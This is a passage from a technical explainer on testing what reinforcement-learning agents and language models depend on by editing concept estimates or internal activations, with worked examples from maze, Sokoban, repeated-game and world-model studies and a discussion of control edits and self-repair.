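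Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' remedy, MixCEM, represents each concept with one part that is the same for every image and another that depends on the image. It multiplies the second part by 1 − H, where H measures the model's uncertainty about the concept on a scale from 0 to 1. This factor is about 0.92 when the concept's probability is 0.99, so most of the additional information gets through, and zero when the probability is 0.5. On noisy images, MixCEM gained much more from corrections than the other models that let additional information through, though it didn't always recover its accuracy on clean images. It also relies on the model being uncertain when the input is strange, because a model that is confidently wrong would still let the distorted information through.

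Leaked information doesn't always spoil an intervention. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) reports that several models designed to leak respond to corrections just as well as models with very little leakage do. It argues that this is possible if the correction leaves the leaked information intact and the information about each concept stays in that concept's own part of the network. Verghese and colleagues prove that even when one of two formal conditions proposed for this kind of benign leakage holds exactly and the other almost exactly, correcting a concept can increase the average error by any amount. The predictor may have learned to handle a mistaken estimate together with the leaked information that usually accompanies it, and the correction separates the two.

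### Training with interventions

Designers can also make interventions familiar by including them in training. One procedure, RandInt, randomly replaces each concept estimate with its true value. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use a probability of 0.25 and report that it had already improved how earlier models responded to corrections. Other models are *intervention-aware*, meaning their training loss includes the errors they make after an intervention.

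The details of that loss matter. Verghese and colleagues trained models on photographs of birds, using 80 different sets of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. When the loss included the error after all 50 corrections, the models did slightly better with every concept corrected than with none. But in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the model still did worse at some point than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for any single correction that increased the error reduced this figure to 51.4 per cent and made the worst increase along the way more than ten times smaller on average. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78 per cent.

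These methods train a model to handle true values, which helps a person who wants to correct its mistakes. A test of coordination writes in values that carry no information about the teammate, so training with true values would not prepare the model well for it. The designer would have to train the cook with those uninformative values, and the cook would then learn to act without the information. Verghese and colleagues' penalty works similarly. It holds the concept estimates fixed and adjusts the rest of the model, including the part that turns concepts into a prediction. In an agent, that part is the action head, whose behaviour the experimenter is trying to discover.

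The traffic-light game shows how completely this can change an agent. Suppose the training program overwrites the estimate with "green" at a random fraction q of the steps. The action head can't tell a real "green" from a false one. When it receives "green", the light is really green with probability 1 / (1 + q), so going earns on average

1 × 1 / (1 + q) − 3 × q / (1 + q) = (1 − 3q) / (1 + q).

This is negative if q is more than a third. The best policy is then to wait at every light, so a well-trained agent's return is zero with or without the intervention, whereas the same intervention reduced the original agent's return by 7 points. The experimenter would have removed both the unfamiliar input and the agent's dependence on the concept estimate.

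Intervention training has a different result if the agent also estimates whether the cars in the next lane are moving, an estimate that agrees with the light 90 per cent of the time. With q at one third, a "green" is right about 96 per cent of the time when those cars are moving, but only 25 per cent when they are stationary. The agent learns to go when the light estimate is "green" and the cars are moving, so it now depends on the neighbouring cars, which the original agent ignored.

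Both new agents would handle the intervention better than the original, and a designer might prefer the second for that reason. But testing them could not show what the original agent had depended on, so an experimenter would have to test the original to find out.

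## Interventions on agents without a concept layer

Most reinforcement-learning agents have no layer of named concept estimates. Retraining an agent with such a layer would produce a different agent, so researchers have to work with an existing agent's network as it is to learn what the agent depends on. Poupart and colleagues call methods that do this *direct interpretability* and argue for using them on teams of agents.

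The experimenter first has to find where the network represents a concept. She can then intervene on that representation much as she would on a concept estimate.

### Finding a concept and editing it

A concept might correspond to the activity of a single unit or, in a network that processes an image or a grid, to a *channel*, a map that holds one number for each location. It can also correspond to a *direction*, a pattern of activity spread across many units. A linear probe scores each possible value of a concept by multiplying the activations by a list of weights and adding up the results, and each list of weights gives a direction. The experimenter can also get a direction by recording the average activations in two situations, such as with and without a teammate in view, and subtracting one average from the other.

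Let h be the activations and d a direction of length 1. The dot product h · d measures how far the activations extend along d. Two common edits are

h′ = h + αd, which adds the direction with strength α, and

h′ = h − (h · d)d, which removes it, or *projects it out*.

For example, with two units, let h = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), so h · d = 2. Adding d gives (2.6, 1.8) and raises the dot product to 3. Projecting d out gives (0.8, −0.6) and lowers it to 0.

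Adding a concept's direction to the agent's representation and projecting that direction out both give less control than overwriting a concept estimate. Adding the direction shifts the representation by a fixed amount from a starting point that depends on the observation, so the same shift may be enough at one step and too small at the next. Projecting the direction out always sets the component along it to zero, which may represent a particular value of the concept, as it can in a concept layer.

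Without a labelled layer, the experimenter is also less certain what the edit has changed. The representation they find may be incomplete, the network may have a copy elsewhere, or the same units may also carry other information. Like leakage in a concept layer, these problems can hide a real dependence or suggest a false one.

### Control edits

Because of this uncertainty, the experimenter has to compare her edit with several others:

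| Comparison | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| No edit | Whether the agent would have behaved that way anyway |
| Activity copied from a situation where the concept has the same value | Whether the edited units carry other information that matters |
| A random direction of equal size | Whether any disturbance that large has the same effect |
| An equal number of other units | Whether losing any units would do as much harm |
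| The wrong object, place or time | Whether the effect is specific to the intended target |
| A real change in the environment | How large an effect a complete edit should have |

Random directions are a fairly lenient control. In a layer with n units, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 1/√n with any given direction, or 0.18 for 32 units and 0.017 for 3,600. If behaviour depends on only a few directions, a random edit mostly changes activity that has no effect on the rest of the network. An edit that works better than a random one is doing more than adding noise, but many other directions might work just as well. An edit aimed at the wrong target is a stricter comparison because it uses a direction that behaviour probably depends on.

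A random direction is an even weaker control for projecting out, because the activations have such a small component along it that removing it changes almost nothing. A fairer control would remove a component along some other direction that is as large as the one removed in the original intervention.

### Grid-like units and cheese channels

An early example of the method is a navigation study by Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*. They trained a recurrent network, which carries activity over from one step to the next, to track its position from its own movements. Some of its units became active at regularly spaced locations, like the grid cells in mammals' brains. The researchers then used the network as part of an agent that had to find a goal. Silencing the most grid-like units lowered the agent's score more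 than silencing other units did.

That experiment measured reward, so the result shows that the grid-like units helped the agent reach its goals, but does not by itself show what information they supplied. An agent that has lost track of its own position may score as badly as one that has lost the direction of the goal.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, chose outcomes that reveal more about the information involved. They studied an agent that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5-by-5 corner. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

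About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map. The researchers looked at these channels and found 11 that were active at the location of the cheese. They then ran the network on one maze while copying in the activity of these 11 channels from another maze. In 200 mazes, they checked the agent's most likely action at the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. Copying from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed that action in 40 per cent of cases. Copying from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11 per cent, so the channels also carry some information about other things.

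A second measurement averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. Copying the cheese channels from a maze with the cheese in a random place changed the probabilities by 1.26 per cent, and copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed them by 0.88 per cent. For 11 randomly chosen other channels, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. The cheese channels therefore matter more than other channels, but about 70 per cent of their effect remains when the location of the cheese is unchanged. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this result is weaker than their hypothesis would predict. The best move probably doesn't depend on the cheese at most squares, so the average may understate the channels' effect at squares where it does.

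The researchers also edited the channels by hand to send the agent to chosen locations. They removed the cheese, set a single activation in one channel to +5.5 at the chosen location, and calculated the probability of each action on the shortest path there. The geometric mean of these probabilities averaged 0.647 in 13-by-13 mazes, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. On a ten-step path, 0.647 means that the agent has a 1.3 per cent chance of following the shortest path without a wrong step, and 0.695 means a 2.6 per cent chance. The agent may still arrive by a less direct route.

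Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also tracks cheese through mechanisms they did not find. That is likely, though part of the difference may arise because one large activation only crudely imitates the activity that real cheese produces.

They also recorded the activations in a maze with and without cheese and took the difference, a "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. An experimenter who had only added the vector might have concluded that it was irrelevant.

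Return would have been a poor outcome measure for these experiments. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the cheese and nothing otherwise, so its return would be zero whether an edit sent it to the chosen square or left it wandering. The action probabilities distinguish these two cases, but they don't show how much reward the agent loses when it lacks information about the cheese.

### Changing a Sokoban agent's plan

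An edit to a plan should change what the agent does many steps later. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent whose network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board.

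Linear probes were trained to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". The predictions for all the squares map the agent's future route.

To change the plan, the researchers added a probe's weights to the activations at particular squares. If wₖ is the list of weights for direction k, adding it raises the probe's score for k by wₖ · wₖ, its squared length. It also changes the score for every other direction j by wⱼ · wₖ.

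They built levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent or for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. At every step, the researchers added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had set off along it. The edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. These are the success rates, in per cent, averaged over five separately trained probes and five random ones whose weights were scaled to a similar size:

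| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Requiring the agent to solve a whole level by a specified route is a strict test, because an edit that merely confused the agent would usually leave the level unsolved. Reward or the plain success rate would have been much less informative. A level counts as solved even if the agent takes a longer route, so the success rate could have stayed the same even if the agent's behaviour had changed completely.

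The random vectors worked surprisingly often. For the agent's route, their success rates had a standard deviation of 33 to 38 points, so some must have steered the agent often and others hardly at all. The random vectors may have worked because the researchers added them all along the short route, where any disturbance might make the agent avoid it. When the researchers left the short route unedited, even the trained probes succeeded less often, especially with the agent's own route. For the box's route in layer 1, the gap between trained and random probes is less than two standard deviations of the random results, so the evidence there is weak. The 200 levels of each type are 25 designs in eight orientations, so they provide less evidence than 200 unrelated levels would.

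Bush and colleagues also used edits to help the agent. They designed 200 levels in which it always pushed a nearby box onto a target at the entrance to a corridor, blocking the way to another box. The unedited agent solved none of them, but it solved most when given a few extra steps to compute before moving. Adding a suitable direction at the start had a similar effect. An improvement is harder to explain as damage than a fall in performance would be. However, a disturbance might also stop the agent from making this mistake by chance, so the researchers again compared the results with random vectors.

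In these levels, the success of an edit depended heavily on the layer. In layer 2, adding a direction for the agent's own route was highly successful, but adding one for the box worked no better than adding a random vector. In layer 3, the edit for the box worked much better than the one for the agent. The probes had predicted both concepts about equally well from every layer, so their accuracy was a poor guide to where an edit would work.

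Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for the plan directly in the channels of another network with the same architecture. They inspected all 96 channels and labelled 59 as *path channels*, which show where the agent or a box will move. To test the labels, they set each chosen channel's stored value from the previous step to zero and let the network recompute the channel from current information. This stopped the channel from carrying a plan from one step to the next, but kept its activity closer to normal than holding it at zero would have.

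Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing that of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which cut the share by 41.3 per cent. These drops measure how much the agent needs the stored information to solve levels. Any duplication between the path channels is at most partial, because the agent should have lost very little in the last test if the 22 path channels left intact had held full copies of the plan.

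Taufeeque and colleagues also tested whether editing the activity could make the agent take a different next action. Over 10,000 recorded steps, the edits succeeded at these rates:

| What the researchers edited | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels covering every square | 99.7 |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1 |
| Box path channels | 86.3 |
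| Agent path channels | 53.2 |
| Probe directions for boxes | 82.5 |
| Probe directions for the agent | 20.7 |

The channels nearest the output have the highest success rates, as expected, since overwriting the chosen action itself would succeed every time without showing how the agent chose it. A change in the next action shows that the edited activity can control behaviour at that moment. Evidence for a plan has to come from later moves, as in the levels with two routes, or from the loss of success when the agent can't store the plan.

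The 53.2 per cent for the agent path channels is low partly because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers included steps when it was. The 20.7 per cent for the agent's probe directions is far below the 90 per cent or more that Bush and colleagues achieved, but they used a different network, tested it in levels designed to offer a clear choice, and repeated their edits throughout the episode. Success rates depend on the test as well as the representation, so rates from different studies are hard to compare.

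The channels also carry information that the probes missed. Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions at different times. Bush and colleagues defined their concept as the next push from a square, so it leaves out any later push. In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, a separate set of long-term channels stores the later push until the earlier one is over, and the activity then moves to the short-term channels. Editing only the direction of the next push could therefore leave the rest of the plan unchanged.

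### Language models in repeated games

Language models that play games against each other have no concept layer, and the text they read before each move includes their earlier moves. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of models play ten rounds of simple games. In some games, each player could send a short, non-binding message before every move. Messages reduced the rate at which players switched between their two available actions from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent, averaged over four models, four games and six ways of describing each game.

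To find out what inside the models might support this persistence, the researchers studied two of them, Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon 3 7B, as they played the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each layer, they computed a direction as the average difference between activations after messages about mutual benefit and activations after messages that put the sender first. Both groups contained equal shares of cases in which the partner had just cooperated or defected, because the direction might otherwise have reflected the partner's last move.

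They then projected out this direction whenever a model chose an action, but not when it wrote messages, and replayed the whole game. Each edited game had an unedited counterpart with the same description and random seed. The edit had no significant effect up to layer 18 of 28, but it increased switching in both models at layers 20, 22 and 24. The largest change in Qwen was at layer 22, where the switching rate rose from 6.0 to 70.0 per cent.

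The researchers replayed the whole game, and both players read each changed move before choosing the next one, so the 70 per cent includes the consequences of earlier changes. It is a poor measure of how often the edit would change a move after a fixed history.

Qwen's choices remained confident under the edit. Their average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.125, compared with 0.693 for an even choice between two actions. The edit made the model alternate rather than choose at random. Qwen also alternates without messages, switching 85.2 per cent of the time in this game. Removing the direction may have removed the influence of the messages, or it may have disrupted the model more generally and returned it to its usual behaviour.

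Losing the influence of the messages would not obviously explain Falcon's result, however. Its switching rate rose by 58.1 percentage points at layer 20, so the rate after the edit must have been at least 58.1 per cent, compared with 52.3 per cent for Falcon without messages in the main experiment.

A control edit could help to decide between these explanations, but Lorè and colleagues used random directions as controls only when adding a direction, not when projecting one out. They say that the result shows sensitivity to removing this component, not that the component is special. Messages about mutual benefit also tend to favour a different action from selfish ones, so the direction could represent the tone of the message, the action it recommends, or both.

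The outcome measured was the rate of switching, and measuring payoffs could have given a different result. In this game, each player earns 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If they alternate together between cooperating and defecting, each averages 2. An edit that made players alternate would therefore lower a cooperative pair's payoffs by 1 point per player per round and raise a hostile pair's by the same amount, so the average across both kinds of pair might not change.

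### Editing a predicted future

A *world model* is a network that predicts how an environment will develop. Some agents use one to plan, so it is useful to know whether editing its internal state can produce a coherent alternative future. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained a small world model to predict the motion of two discs that can collide. The model's internal state is a list of 192 numbers.

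The researchers wanted to change one disc's velocity by editing the network's state. For 1,024 examples, they showed the network the same history with and without a change in velocity and recorded the difference in its state. They then extracted the few directions that accounted for most of the variation in these differences, and fitted a simple formula that calculates how far to move along each direction, given the discs' current positions and velocities and the requested change.

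The researchers edited the state once and let the network predict the next 12 steps without further observations or edits. The predicted motion had to match a simulation in which the disc had the new velocity. Editing one or two directions was not enough, and four was the smallest number tried that met the criteria they had set in advance.

They then repeated the procedure on three newly trained networks. Two passed whether or not the discs collided. The third passed when the discs collided but failed when they did not, because only 71.1 per cent of its predictions in those cases met every requirement. Random edits of equal size failed in all three networks, and edits to the wrong disc or at the wrong time did not produce the intended motion.

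Liu and Chen first checked that networks observing the changed velocity directly could predict the right motion. Otherwise, a failed edit might have reflected the networks' inability to predict that motion rather than a problem with the edit. The check serves the same purpose as placing real cheese in the maze.

An edit intended to change a disc's position met the basic test of accuracy in all three networks used for development, but so did a random edit and no edit at all. Presumably the shifts in position were so small that the original prediction was already close enough to pass. Without these two controls, the intended edit would have seemed completely successful.

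One step after the velocity edit, less than 3 per cent of its effect, by the researchers' measure, remained within the four edited directions. The rest had spread through the other dimensions of the state. Editing four directions is therefore enough to introduce a new velocity, but projecting out the same directions a step later might remove very little of it.

The study involves no agent, action choice or reward. It shows that an edit can change a prediction coherently over time, but not whether an agent that plans with the model would act on the new prediction. Testing that would require running such an agent with the edited state.

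### When the network compensates

*Self-repair* occurs when an edit to one part of a network causes another part to change its output in a way that makes up for some of the loss. It differs from ordinary redundancy, in which two parts supply the same information all along. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described self-repair in language models. When they disabled one attention layer, which moves information between words, a later layer often compensated.

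Suppose an agent's score for turning left is the sum of two parts. Part A normally contributes 3 and part B contributes 1, for a total of 4. Part B receives A's output and contributes more when that output is missing. If an experimenter removes A's output, B's contribution rises to 3.5, so the total falls only from 4 to 3.5. The experimenter measures an effect of 0.5, although A normally supplies three quarters of the score.

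She can detect this by silencing A while holding B at its value from the unedited run. The score then falls to 1, an effect of 3. Both figures are correct. The 3 is what A contributes directly in normal running, and the 0.5 is what the agent loses if A fails and everything else can respond. The same distinction arises in a team when a partner takes over an overwritten agent's work.

A concept bottleneck policy gives less room for this kind of repair, because overwriting one concept estimate leaves the others at that step unchanged.

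In a recurrent agent, new observations can also undo an edit. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across the Sokoban agent's planned route in the middle of a level, their probes decoded a new plan that went around it. A network that keeps revising its plan might also replace an edited plan with its original one. This may be one reason why repeating an edit at every step works well, and why a single edit with no lasting effect is poor evidence that the agent doesn't use the representation. Liu and Chen's world model received no observations after the edit, so new input could not undo the edit. To measure how quickly an agent undoes an edit, the experimenter could edit the plan once and probe it at each later step.
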